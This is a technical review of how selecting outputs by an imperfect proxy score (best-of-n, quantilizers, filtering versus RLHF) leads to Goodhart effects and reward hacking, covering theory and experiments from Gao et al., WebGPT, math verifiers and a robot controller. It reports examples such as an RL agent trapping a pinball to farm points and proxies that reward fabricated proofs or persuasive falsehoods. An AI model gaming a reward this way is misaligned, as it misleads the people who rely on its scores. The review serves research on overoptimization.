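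Even in the top row, q can be too small. If scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a 0.1-quantilizer guarantees 1.75 − 10k and plain imitation guarantees −k. Quantilizing has the better guarantee only if k is below about 0.19, so the designer needs some estimate of the harm already present in the imitator's behavior.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with faulty scores, using models trained on the highest-scoring human demonstrations. In all three, a reinforcement learning agent got a high score in an unintended way and did badly on the true objective. In Video Pinball, for instance, it trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce forever. The quantilizers beat these agents in every task, but they didn't always beat plain imitation. Training on the top 1% of demonstrations gave much better results than imitation in a task where a one-legged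 figure hops forward, while the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee applied only in Video Pinball, where they did worse. A finite set of demonstrations and imperfect training both weaken the theoretical result.

### Whether filtering is safer than reinforcement learning

Developers can also raise the proxy score by training the model on it directly, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Buck (2022) wrote in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* that RLHF did not seem worse than prompting or filtering for making a model helpful. A long dispute followed in the comments on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research.

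The commenter davidad argued that filtering is safer than training. Human raters make systematic mistakes, such as preferring an impressive made-up answer to "I don't know". But in ordinary text, the features that impress raters tend to occur with the features they care about. For example, impressive reasoning is more often coherent. A filter chooses among texts in which this correlation still holds. Training can break the correlation by making the model better at impressing people without making it more accurate, which is a case of causal Goodhart.

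Sam Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, built a small model of this argument. In it, three components compete for control of the output. One makes the output both true and persuasive, one makes it only true, and one makes it only persuasive. They start with equal weight, and their strengths average 1, 1 and 2 and vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1. The average output then has persuasiveness 1 and truth 0.67. Picking the most persuasive of 36 samples raises persuasiveness to about 2 and truth to about 1.17. Training that can only change the weights puts all the weight on the component that is only persuasive, so persuasiveness also reaches 2 but truth falls to 0.

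Buck replied that RLHF with a KL penalty ideally only reweights the imitator's outputs, as filtering does. To know whether RLHF is worse than best-of-n at the same score, one would need further assumptions about how score and quality are related. Gui and colleagues found that best-of-n nearly matches RLHF with a rescaled reward, which supports Buck's reply. Paul Christiano pointed out that Marks's model cannot represent the optimum because it can only reallocate fixed weights. Marks himself gave the example little weight and doubted that it explains the Goodhart effects observed in RLHF, since they also occur with best-of-n.

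In another example, from Erik Jenner, score and quality are normally distributed and positively correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, picking the top score among 1,000 samples raises the score by 3.2 standard deviations and quality by 1.6. Training could instead raise the score by 3.2 and leave quality unchanged, but this would produce a KL divergence of 7.0 nats from the original distribution, compared with 5.3 if both shifted in line with the correlation. An ideal optimizer with a KL penalty would therefore preserve the correlation. davidad's concern still applies if the penalty is weak or the model cannot represent the optimum. After learning that RLHF used such a penalty on the whole policy, davidad felt only slightly better about RLHF, because a weak penalty does little and a very strong one prevents the model from learning from feedback.

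Rohin Shah expected filtering to suffer more from extremal Goodhart than RLHF does, because filtering can raise the score only by finding more extreme samples, while training can also improve how the model produces good answers. davidad thought this was a minor problem because some of the answers people approve of most are also among the most useful. Jenner was less sure, since the answers that look best might be simple and false. He suggested that filtering may seem safer only because people never filter hard enough for the samples to please raters as much as a trained model's outputs do.

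Buck cited experiments by Gao and colleagues in which true reward had a similar relationship to proxy reward under best-of-n and reinforcement learning. LawrenceC, another commenter, pointed out that reinforcement learning produces a larger KL divergence at equal proxy reward. That could matter for harms that neither reward measures, because only filtering caps how much they can increase. LawrenceC also observed that reinforcement learning regularly finds text more than 30 nats away from what the original model would produce. Matching that with best-of-n would take about 10^13 samples per answer, and LawrenceC did not think the result would clearly be safe either. Nobody can filter whole answers that hard because it takes too many samples, but sixteen rounds of best-of-16 within one answer allow a divergence of 29 nats.

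## How much selection it takes for errors in the score to dominate

The amount of selection it takes for errors in a proxy score to outweigh the gains depends less on the errors' average size than on which outputs they affect. A score with a smaller average error can start lowering quality after a few dozen draws, even when a noisier score can keep raising it for as many draws as is practical.

### Independent noise

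In the first section's model of a noisy score, s = v + ε, suppose quality v and noise ε both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The two are statistically interchangeable, so they have the same expected value at any given score. Since they add up to s, that value is s/2.

If the variances differ, k = Var(v) / (Var(v) + Var(ε)) replaces one half in the regressional formula. This is because v − ks is uncorrelated with s. For normal variables, v − ks is therefore independent of s, so it averages zero at every score.

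Let M_n be the expected highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so best-of-n gives an average score of √2 · M_n and an average quality of half that. For n = 16, M_n is 1.77, so the score rises by 2.5 and quality by 1.25. For n = 1,000, the gains are 4.6 and 2.3. The gap between score and quality is already 0.4 at n = 2 and keeps growing with n, but average quality never falls.

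Quality rises slowly with the number of draws. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites the classical result that M_n is at most √(2 ln n). Going from a thousand draws to a million raises quality only from 2.3 to 3.4. Because the score is noisy, it takes 1,000 draws here to reach the quality that about 55 would give with a perfect score.

The score also becomes less informative among the highest-scoring samples. Its correlation with quality is 0.71 across all samples but only 0.25 within the top 0.1% by score. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) calls this pattern "benign", meaning that the correlation among selected outputs goes to zero while their expected quality still goes to infinity.

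Gao and colleagues point out that if regressional Goodhart were the only kind present, true reward would always rise with the proxy. In their experiments it eventually fell, and they expect that extremal Goodhart was the main cause.

### A rare flaw

Now suppose that one sample in 1,000 has a defect that the score rewards, such as a fabricated proof that looks complete. These samples outscore all the others, and their true quality is −5. Best-of-n returns a flawed sample whenever it draws at least one. Otherwise it returns an ordinary sample with an average quality of M_n/√2, as before. The overall average is

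quality(n) = 0.999^n · M_n/√2 − 5 · (1 − 0.999^n)

| n | Average quality without the flaw | Chance of returning a flawed sample | Average quality with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.2% | 0.39 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.6% | 1.15 |
| 40 | 1.53 | 3.9% | 1.27 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 9.5% | 1.13 |
| 350 | 2.07 | 30% | −0.02 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 63% | −2.32 |

The proxy score keeps rising as n grows, but quality peaks near n = 40, at a KL divergence of only 2.7 nats. By n = 350 the gains from selection are gone, and at n = 1,000 the output is much worse than an unselected sample.

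The peak comes where the expected gain from another draw equals the expected loss. At n = 40, one more draw improves the best ordinary sample by about 0.007 on average. That draw also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, which would replace a winner of quality 1.5 with one of quality −5, so the expected loss is 0.0065. As n grows, the gain shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, while the expected loss hardly changes.

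As a rule of thumb, quality starts to fall well before n reaches one over the flaw's frequency. Here that figure is 1,000, and quality peaks at about 4% of it. If the flaw is ten times rarer, the peak moves to about n = 320, or 3% of 10,000. The peak also depends on how severe the flaw is. With a frequency of 1 in 1,000, the best n is about 90 if flawed samples have a quality of −1, but only about 7 if their quality is −50.

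Such a flaw is easy to miss when testing the imitator. A developer would have to check about 3,000 random samples for a 95% chance of finding a flawed one, but only about 75 best-of-40 winners, because selection makes the flaw more common.

### Heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors

Extreme errors can cancel the benefits of selection even if the errors are unrelated to quality. Suppose the score has the same normal noise as before, but a glitch also gives one sample in 1,000, chosen at random, an enormous score. Quality then peaks at about 1.6 near n = 130. It falls to 0.8 by n = 1,000 and nearly to zero by n = 10,000, because best-of-n almost always returns a glitched sample by then, and glitched samples are no better than average.

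Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this for threshold filters. They assume that error is independent of quality and has a heavy tail, sufficiently heavier than that of quality. As the threshold rises, the expected quality of the outputs that pass it returns to the imitator's average.

The reason is that a heavy tail is nearly flat far from the center. Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ and the threshold is a total score of 100. An output of quality 1 then needs an error of at least 99 to pass, and an output of quality −1 needs at least 101. The better output is only 6% more likely to pass, so passing is almost no evidence of quality. With standard normal error, the better output is about 32,000 times as likely to pass even at a threshold of 5.

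A second theorem covers independent errors with light tails, meaning that the chance of an error above t + 1 becomes negligible compared with the chance of one above t as t grows. Normal noise is an example. With such errors, if quality has no upper limit, the expected quality of the selected outputs grows without limit as the threshold rises. Exponentially distributed errors narrowly fail the light-tail condition, because each extra point reduces the probability by the same factor. If quality is standard normal and the error exceeds x with probability e^(−x), the average quality of the selected outputs levels off at 1.

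Both theorems also apply to best-of-n. Given the runner-up's score, the winner is a random sample from everything that scores higher, which is what a filter with that score as its threshold returns. The threshold rises as n grows.

When rewards have heavy tails, a KL penalty can allow an arbitrarily high average score at a tiny divergence. Best-of-n avoids this problem. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) considers rewards whose chance of exceeding t shrinks roughly like exp(−t^θ), with θ below 1 for heavy tails. Under best-of-n, the average reward then grows no faster than about (ln n)^(1/θ). This limits score inflation, but quality can still return to the imitator's average.

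### When errors depend on quality

The independence assumption fails whenever a score's errors differ between good and bad outputs. This happens with the fabricated proofs above, and with a reward model that overrates flattering answers if those answers tend to be worse. Kwa and colleagues say that the assumption seems to fail in practice. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed. If the errors were also independent, more optimization should have kept helping, but Gao and colleagues had observed a decline. Kwa and colleagues favor the explanation that the errors depend on quality, although they allow that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones.

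Even if a score is right on average at every level of quality, stronger selection can eventually stop improving quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is standard normal, and the score is exact for outputs with quality below −1 or above 1. Scores for outputs in between include normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The highest scores then come almost entirely from this middle group, so the quality of the selected outputs can't keep growing. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0. Their assumptions give 1, since selection still favors the top of the middle group, but either limit supports their point.

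Expected quality can go to minus infinity as selection increases, even when the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) construct such a case in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. This is possible because selection depends on how often very large errors occur, which the mean and variance only loosely limit.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) applies the same idea to questions with right and wrong answers. Let the scores of correct answers be normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers normal with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises with n and then falls. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

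n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

This is an approximation for large n and does not give the exact peak, but it shows how sensitive the turning point is to the spread of wrong answers' scores. Suppose correct answers' scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and wrong answers' scores have mean 0. Then n* is about 3,000 if the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25, but only about 7 if it is 1.5. Yet the two scoring methods perform almost equally well in an ordinary test, ranking a correct answer above a wrong one 73% and 71% of the time.

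### How many peaks quality can have

All these cases fit one formula. Let V(u) be the average true quality of the imitator's outputs at score rank u, where u = 0.9 means that an output outscores 90% of the others. Then

quality(n) = ∫ V(u) · n · u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1

*Whether or Where?* (2026) points out that best-of-n depends on the score only through this curve. A developer can use a single pool of samples with both scores and true quality ratings to estimate average quality for every n up to the pool's size.

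Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of formula in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* to study the shape of quality(n). They conclude that it has at most one turning point, so quality can improve steadily, decline steadily, rise and then fall (which they call reward hacking), or fall and then rise (which they call "reward grokking").

They state this for any bounded measure of quality, which is too general. Suppose V is 0 for the bottom half of scores, 1 from the 50th to the 90th percentile, 0 from there to the 99.9th, and 1 above that. Average quality is then 0.61 at n = 3, 0.05 at n = 45 and 0.63 at n = 1,000, so it changes direction twice. The proof uses a theorem that limits how often an average can change sign as the weights shift steadily upward, but applies it to a function that itself changes with n.

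The theorem does support a narrower result, which is that quality(n) crosses any fixed level of quality no more often than V(u) does. If V rises with the score and then falls, as in the rare-flaw example, it crosses each level at most twice, first upward and then downward. Quality(n) must do the same, so it has at most one peak.

At a peak in quality, shifting more weight to the top ranks gains nothing. A small increase in n makes outputs above the rank e^(−1/n) more likely and outputs below it less likely. At n = 40 this rank is the 97.5th percentile, so whether a larger n helps depends on how the top 2.5% of outputs compare with the rest, weighted by how much each one's probability changes. A developer who raises n until measured quality starts to fall will find the best value if there is only one peak. With a more irregular score, quality might recover later or fall again.

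### A worst-case bound on the loss

A developer usually knows only the score's average error on ordinary samples. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) work out what this guarantees for best-of-n in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* They define *regret* as the average true quality of some better policy π* minus that of best-of-n. Scores and true quality both run from 0 to R, and MSE is the mean squared difference between them over samples from the imitator, π0. The *coverage* coefficient C is the average density ratio π*(y)/π0(y) over answers y drawn from π*. A large C means that the imitator rarely produces the answers π* would give.

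If n is at least a few times C, then up to a constant factor

regret ≤ R · C · ln(R/√MSE) / n + √(n · MSE)

The first term is the shortfall from drawing too few samples. If π*'s typical answers are ten times as likely under π* as under the imitator, best-of-n needs at least several tens of draws to make it fairly certain that one is as good. This term falls in proportion to 1/n.

The second term accounts for errors in the score. Because the density ratio of best-of-n never exceeds n, the mean squared error over the selected outputs is at most n · MSE. The average error is therefore at most √(n · MSE), a bound that grows without limit as n increases.

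If R = 1, C = 10 and the typical error √MSE is 0.01, then, ignoring the constant and the logarithm, the two terms are 1 and 0.03 at n = 10, 0.1 and 0.1 at n = 100, and 0.001 and 1 at n = 10,000. The best n is therefore around 100. In general, the best n grows as (R · C/√MSE)^(2/3), so making the typical error ten times smaller increases it by a factor of less than five.

If no answer is more than ten times as likely under π* as under the imitator, the first term shrinks much faster, roughly as exp(−n/10). About 46 draws are then enough, and the total falls from 0.2 to about 0.08. An ideal filter that kept the best tenth of answers by true quality would stay within this tenfold limit. For most policies worth competing with, however, Huang and colleagues expect the largest density ratio to be far above the average. They prove that best-of-n can then do worse than the same scores allow, even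 with the best choice of n. More cautious selection rules can close this gap.

In the worst case, regret can grow with n as the error term does. For every sufficiently large n, Huang and colleagues construct a problem where the regret is about √(n · MSE), apart from logarithmic factors, by placing the errors on outputs so rare that they appear only when n is large. Not every score causes such losses. The independent normal noise in the first example has a mean squared error of 1, and quality never falls. If the flawed samples in the second example all score 8, they raise the mean squared error only from 1.00 to 1.17, yet they make best-of-1,000 worse than no selection. A developer can therefore use the bound to find which values of n are safe for a given average error, but a score may still work well at much larger n.

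Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object more generally, in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, to comparisons with the best possible policy because they cannot distinguish an outcome that is merely less good than it could be from one that does harm. A regret of 0.5 might mean a smaller improvement over the imitator or a decline below it.

### Average quality or win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that mean squared error and average quality are often the wrong measures for best-of-n. Mean squared error depends on the scale of the scores, which doesn't affect which sample best-of-n selects. Evaluators also often report the rate at which people prefer one system's answers to another's, rather than average quality. Sriraman and Block therefore measure the win rate in true quality against a fresh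 sample from the imitator. They measure the score's accuracy by its *pairwise error* δ, the chance that the score and true quality disagree about which of two random samples is better, with ties counting half.

Their bound on the shortfall in win rate has the same two parts as before. The error term is now n · δ · ln(1/δ), up to a constant. The coverage term measures the probability that π* assigns to answers with density ratios above about n/ln(1/δ), which best-of-n has too few draws to find reliably. They also prove that no method using the same samples and scores can guarantee a substantially smaller shortfall. So with the right n, best-of-n is optimal for win rate up to a logarithmic factor.

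This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues, whose worst cases rely on rare outputs with very large differences in quality. A terrible answer lowers the win rate no more than one that is only slightly worse than its competitor. When quality is either right or wrong, win rate and average quality are equivalent, and the two analyses agree.

Too large an n still lowers the win rate. In the rare-flaw example, it rises to about 85% near n = 50 and falls to 36% at n = 1,000. The bound is also too pessimistic to locate the peak. If the score's error is independent normal noise with the same variance as quality, the pairwise error is 25%, so the error term exceeds any possible win rate after a few draws, even though more draws always help.

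The choice between win rate and average quality as the measure matters most when the flaw is severe. If the flawed samples have a quality of −50 instead of −5, the win rate at each n stays the same and still peaks near n = 50. But the average quality at n = 50 is −0.9, below that of an unselected sample, while n = 7 would give +0.6. A developer who tunes n by asking people which of two answers they prefer would choose an n near 50.

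## What experiments with best-of-n measured

To find the n at which quality peaks, an experimenter needs the true quality of a very large number of answers, and paying people to judge them all is expensive. In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead of people. Their models are now old, but later experiments still follow the same design.

### A reward model in place of people

The experiment had four steps.

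1. Take a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had earlier trained on human preferences, and treat its score as true quality.
2. Have the imitator, a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on human demonstrations, write 100,000 pairs of answers, and let the gold model pick the better answer in each pair.
3. Train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these choices. Their outputs are the proxy scores.
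4. Select answers by proxy score and record the gold scores of the winners.

As n grew, the gold score first rose and then fell. After shifting the scores so that the imitator averaged zero, Gao and colleagues found that one formula fit the curves:

gold score = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

The constants α and β are fitted to each proxy. The formula expands to α·√KL − β·KL, so the benefit of selection grows with the square root of the KL divergence, while the damage grows linearly with the divergence. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where the damage cancels half of the benefit. It returns to the imitator's level when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak.

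This decline is slow when measured in draws. If quality peaked at best-of-64, or 3.2 nats, it would return to the imitator's level at 12.7 nats, which takes about 890,000 draws. In the previous section's example of a single rare flaw, quality peaked near n = 40 and the gains were gone by n = 350. The slower decline would make sense if the frequency of flaws varied widely across prompts, since each doubling of n would then make a few more of them likely to appear among the draws.

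Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-60,000, at about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the gold scores accurately. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

Larger proxy models gave better results. Both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, and β shrank as the proxy grew. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart, so they interpret this trend as a steady improvement in robustness. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Going over the same data four times made no difference, although four times as much new data helped substantially.

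Imitators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. The larger imitator gained less from selection because it started from a higher score. The comparison covered only these two sizes.

The formula d(α − β ln d) fit the results for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needs more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, partly because its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The two methods look more alike when plotted by proxy score. At first, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in proxy score to match best-of-n, but it eventually reached a higher peak in gold score. Adding a KL penalty did not raise the gold score at any given divergence. It had the same effect as stopping the training early, although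 Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The experiment can't detect errors that the proxy shares with the gold model. If the gold model scores flattering answers too highly, a proxy that learns to do the same shows no measured error. Quality measured by what people really want could therefore start to fall earlier than these curves show.

### Best-of-64 judged by people

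An earlier OpenAI experiment did use human judges. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-based web browser. The model first learned to imitate about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. Then a reward model trained on about 16,000 human comparisons scored 64 answers to each question, each with its own searches and references, and the highest-scoring one was used.

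People preferred the selected answers to the imitation model's unselected answers 68% of the time, counting each tie as half. The reward model scores a best-of-64 answer above a single answer 98.5% of the time, so most of the apparent advantage did not appear in human judgments. Part of the gap probably comes from noise in the human ratings.

The selected answers also beat the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time and the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Imitation alone should not beat the demonstrators more than 50% of the time, except perhaps by making fewer mistakes than they do. Selection therefore seems to have made the model's answers somewhat better than those of the people it imitated.

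Reinforcement learning against the same reward model did less well than best-of-64, winning 58% of comparisons with the imitator, and combining the two did little better than best-of-64 alone. Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that 64 attempts let the system visit many more websites and judge afterwards which ones were useful. They also suggest that the reward model may have been harder to exploit through selection than through reinforcement learning, because it was trained mostly on answers from the imitator and from best-of-n.

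Nakano and colleagues also compared drawing more samples with using a larger model. For a fixed amount of computation, efficient choices were best-of-4 for a model with 760 million parameters, best-of-16 for 13 billion and best-of-64 for 175 billion. These values of n were limited by the computation needed for sampling, not by a fall in quality. The experiment stopped at 3.2 nats, so it did not test stronger selection. The raters also judged each answer using references the model had picked, which the researchers say encourages convincing references over representative ones.

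### How far a given amount of data allows selection to go

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of training data but found no clean rule for its effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, published in September 2026, proposes one. It assumes that true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the developer has M comparisons and allows K nats of divergence, then

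gain in true reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The limit set by K holds for any method of selection. For every positive t, a divergence of K nats allows a gain of at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). For best-of-64, the limit is 2.5 standard deviations, and selecting with a perfect score would gain 2.3 standard deviations.

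M sets a limit because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a new prompt. The data contain no information about the quality of any other answer, so the developer can do no better than choose the best of those 2pM. The highest of m normally distributed values averages at most σ√(2 ln m).

The table shows the limits for p = 1%, a value chosen only for illustration.

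| Comparisons (M) | Largest useful divergence (nats) | n with that divergence | Highest possible gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.6 | 34 | 2.3 |
| 3,000 | 4.1 | 165 | 2.9 |
| 30,000 | 6.4 | 1,630 | 3.6 |
| 300,000 | 8.7 | 16,300 | 4.2 |

The useful number of draws grows roughly in proportion to the data, but the gain grows far more slowly. In the table, 500 times as many comparisons less than double the gain. The paper recommends a divergence budget that grows like ln(pM). A smaller budget misses possible gains, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Since nobody knows p for a real task, a developer can use the rule to adjust the budget as data accumulate, but not to choose the initial budget.

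The law also describes quality leveling off at a ceiling, not declining. The proxy in the proof makes ideal use of the data and rates every unfamiliar answer as average, so stronger selection never favors such answers. A trained reward model can score an unfamiliar answer very highly, and quality can then fall below the ceiling.

To test the law, the researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A 4-billion-parameter language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from real users, and the gold model compared them in pairs. The researchers trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded each proxy's highest average gold score at any n up to 8,192 (about 8 nats).

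For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, one based on √M 80.3%, and a straight line in M 57.1%. These results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they hardly distinguish √(ln M) from ln M. When random noise flipped about a third of the labels, ln M fit the smallest proxy's results very slightly better. For the two larger proxies, trained without noise, √(ln M) fit better by a small but statistically significant margin.

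The fits also test only the height of the peak, not whether it comes at the divergence the rule recommends. But the law fit well even though the gold scores were not exactly normal. On all four prompts the researchers examined closely, low scores were more spread out than high ones.

### Math problems with checkable answers

Researchers can measure true quality without people or a gold model when problems have known solutions. In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. For each of 1,319 test problems, they stored 512 answers from each of three small language models. Two reward models of similar size, OASST (1.4 billion parameters) and the newer Skywork (1.7 billion), scored the answers.

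With OASST, the average score of the selected answers kept rising with n, but accuracy peaked and then fell. The table shows the change in accuracy from a single answer to n = 256, in percentage points.

| Model that wrote the answers | Selected by OASST | Selected by Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +4.2 | +23.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.5 | +15.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −1.5 | +3.1 |

All six results come from the same amount of selection, at most 4.5 nats, so the quality of the scorer determined whether selection produced a large gain or a loss. Gemma's gain with OASST reached at least 4.8 points at a smaller n and had fallen by n = 256. Selection with OASST lowered Qwen's accuracy at every n above 1 that the researchers tried.

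A developer who can check only some of the answers may have trouble finding the peak. Schweisthal and colleagues simulated a developer with 3,973 problems and one checked answer to each. A checked answer is informative about best-of-256 only if it ranks near the top for its problem, so at n = 256 the data were only about as informative as 25 checked answers. In the Qwen and OASST case, choosing the n with the highest estimated accuracy was harmful in 73% of simulations. Keeping n at 1 unless the data supported an improvement with high confidence reduced this to 14%.

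A rising average can also hide problems on which selection lowers accuracy. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* tested the same Skywork model on 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers for each combination. The problems covered competition mathematics, formal proofs and programming as well as GSM8K. Between n = 32 and n = 8,192, overall accuracy rose from 32.6% to 37.3%, but it fell from 15.8% to 3.7% among the cases the researchers classed as reward hacking. Some fall is expected in a group defined by reward hacking.

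In 71% of cases, correct answers scored higher on average but wrong answers' scores varied more, the combination that the previous section linked to accuracy peaking and then declining. Overall accuracy was still rising at n = 8,192, so accuracy on many of these problems may peak at a larger n than was tested.

Suppose instead that a verifier only passes or fails answers, that 20% of answers are correct, and that the verifier passes 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. Then 18% of all answers are correct and pass, while 4% are wrong and pass. If the system returns a random passing answer, more draws never lower its accuracy, but it can't exceed 18/22, or 82%. Accuracy reaches 52% with 4 draws and 80% with 16, compared with 55% and 96% for a verifier that never passes wrong answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that the accuracy lost to passing wrong answers is at most n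 times the average rate at which the verifier passes them. With few draws, such a verifier is therefore almost as good as one that never passes wrong answers.

### A cloned robot controller

The robot experiment by Khattar and colleagues, introduced in the first section, tested selection on the base policy π0.5, a controller cloned from demonstrations. It turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The 60 test cases covered four categories: grasping objects correctly, working near people, avoiding obstacles on a table and avoiding human hands. Each category had five instructions at three levels of difficulty.

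The scoring simulator predicted the result of each of up to 75 candidate movements over the next five control steps. Half of the score was for safety and half for progress on the task. The robot carried out the chosen movement, and the process repeated for up to 200 steps, which allows up to 40 selections per attempt. Each selection has a divergence of at most 3.3 nats, so the divergence for a whole attempt is at most about 133 nats and may be far lower.

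Khattar and colleagues made three versions of the scoring simulator, each with a different error. In the first, they added random noise of about 10 centimeters to the predicted positions of objects. In the other two, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. The table gives results over all 60 tasks, with ten attempts at each.

| Selection | Safe completion | Attempts with a safety violation |
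|---|---|---|
| None (1 candidate) | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| 75 candidates, noisy positions | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| 75 candidates, arm too responsive | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| 75 candidates, arm too unresponsive | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| 75 candidates, accurate scorer | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Averaged over the three errors, safe completion rose to 47.0% and violations fell to 9.1%. These gains are modest. With 600 attempts per row, chance can easily shift a completion rate by 2 points, so the noisy scorer's improvement is too small to be evidence of a benefit. The errors hurt safety more than completion. An accurate scorer more than halved the violations, while the faulty ones removed only about a tenth of them.

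Some groups of tasks got worse as the number of candidates grew.

| Tasks and error | Candidates | Safe completion | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest tasks near people, arm too responsive | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Easiest obstacle tasks, arm too responsive | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% |
| Placing a banana, arm too unresponsive | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |

In the banana task, the robot always finished the job but broke a safety rule more often on the way. Results on the obstacle tasks partly recovered at 75 candidates. Khattar and colleagues chose these cases, as well as the soda and frying-pan tasks described earlier, because they showed the effect strongly. The samples are also small. The drop from 82% to 70% is six attempts out of 50, and the banana result rests on ten attempts at each setting. With so many combinations of task and error, a few large reversals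 could appear by chance. Softer selection and recalibrated scores reduced the harm under some of the errors.

Counts of individual decisions give stronger evidence that selection exploited the scorer's errors. An unsafe movement can get the highest score because the scorer predicts the violation but gives too much credit for progress, which can happen even if every prediction is accurate. It can also get the highest score because the scorer fails to predict the violation.

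To isolate these missed violations, Khattar and colleagues took 40 of the tasks and saved all 75 candidate movements at every decision made with the noisy scorer. They discarded every movement the scorer predicted to be unsafe and chose the remaining movement with the most predicted progress. The chosen movement was actually unsafe 95 times when they considered only the first 5 candidates at each decision, and 161 times when they considered all 75. Both counts come from the same situations, so the increase is due to having more candidates to choose from. In separate runs with the ordinary combined score, as the number of candidates increased, missed violations rose from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm was too unresponsive and from 16 to 42 when it was too responsive.

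A stricter safety filter using the same predictions could not remove these movements, because the scorer had rated them safe. Selection still slightly lowered the overall violation rate, because it also rejected many movements whose dangers the scorer had predicted.

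## Selecting less sharply

Developers can reduce the damage from overrated candidates by weakening the preference for the top score or by correcting the scores before choosing.

### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n draws and scores n answers as usual, then picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(s/β), where s is the answer's score. The temperature β sets how sharply the choice favors high scores. If three answers score 3, 2 and 0, their chances of being picked are as follows.

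| Temperature | Score 3 | Score 2 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 98.2% | 1.8% | under 0.001% |
| 1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 44.4% | 34.6% | 21.0% |

A temperature β near zero gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very high one amounts to taking a single sample from the imitator. If β stays fixed while n grows, the output distribution approaches that of the KL-regularized policy. For scores between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the divergence between the two distributions is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/n. At a temperature of 0.5, 64 draws guarantee a divergence of at most about 0.02 nats. At 0.1, the same guarantee takes about 250,000 draws.

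Like plain best-of-n, soft best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as it was before selection. It also picks candidates with nearly equal scores almost equally often, whereas plain best-of-n always picks the highest. But it gives little protection against a flawed candidate that scores far above the rest. If such a candidate outscores 63 others with equal scores by ten times the temperature, soft best-of-64 still picks it 99.7% of the time.

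Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, a method for choosing the temperature. It needs a pool of answers with both proxy scores and true quality ratings, and it first converts the proxy scores to percentile ranks. Slightly sharper selection raises average quality if the higher-ranked candidates, weighted by their current chances of selection, tend to be better, and lowers it if they tend to be worse. HedgeTune searches for the temperature at which the covariance between rank and true quality, under those weights, is zero. The calibration happens only once, so the true ratings can come from a judge too expensive for everyday use.

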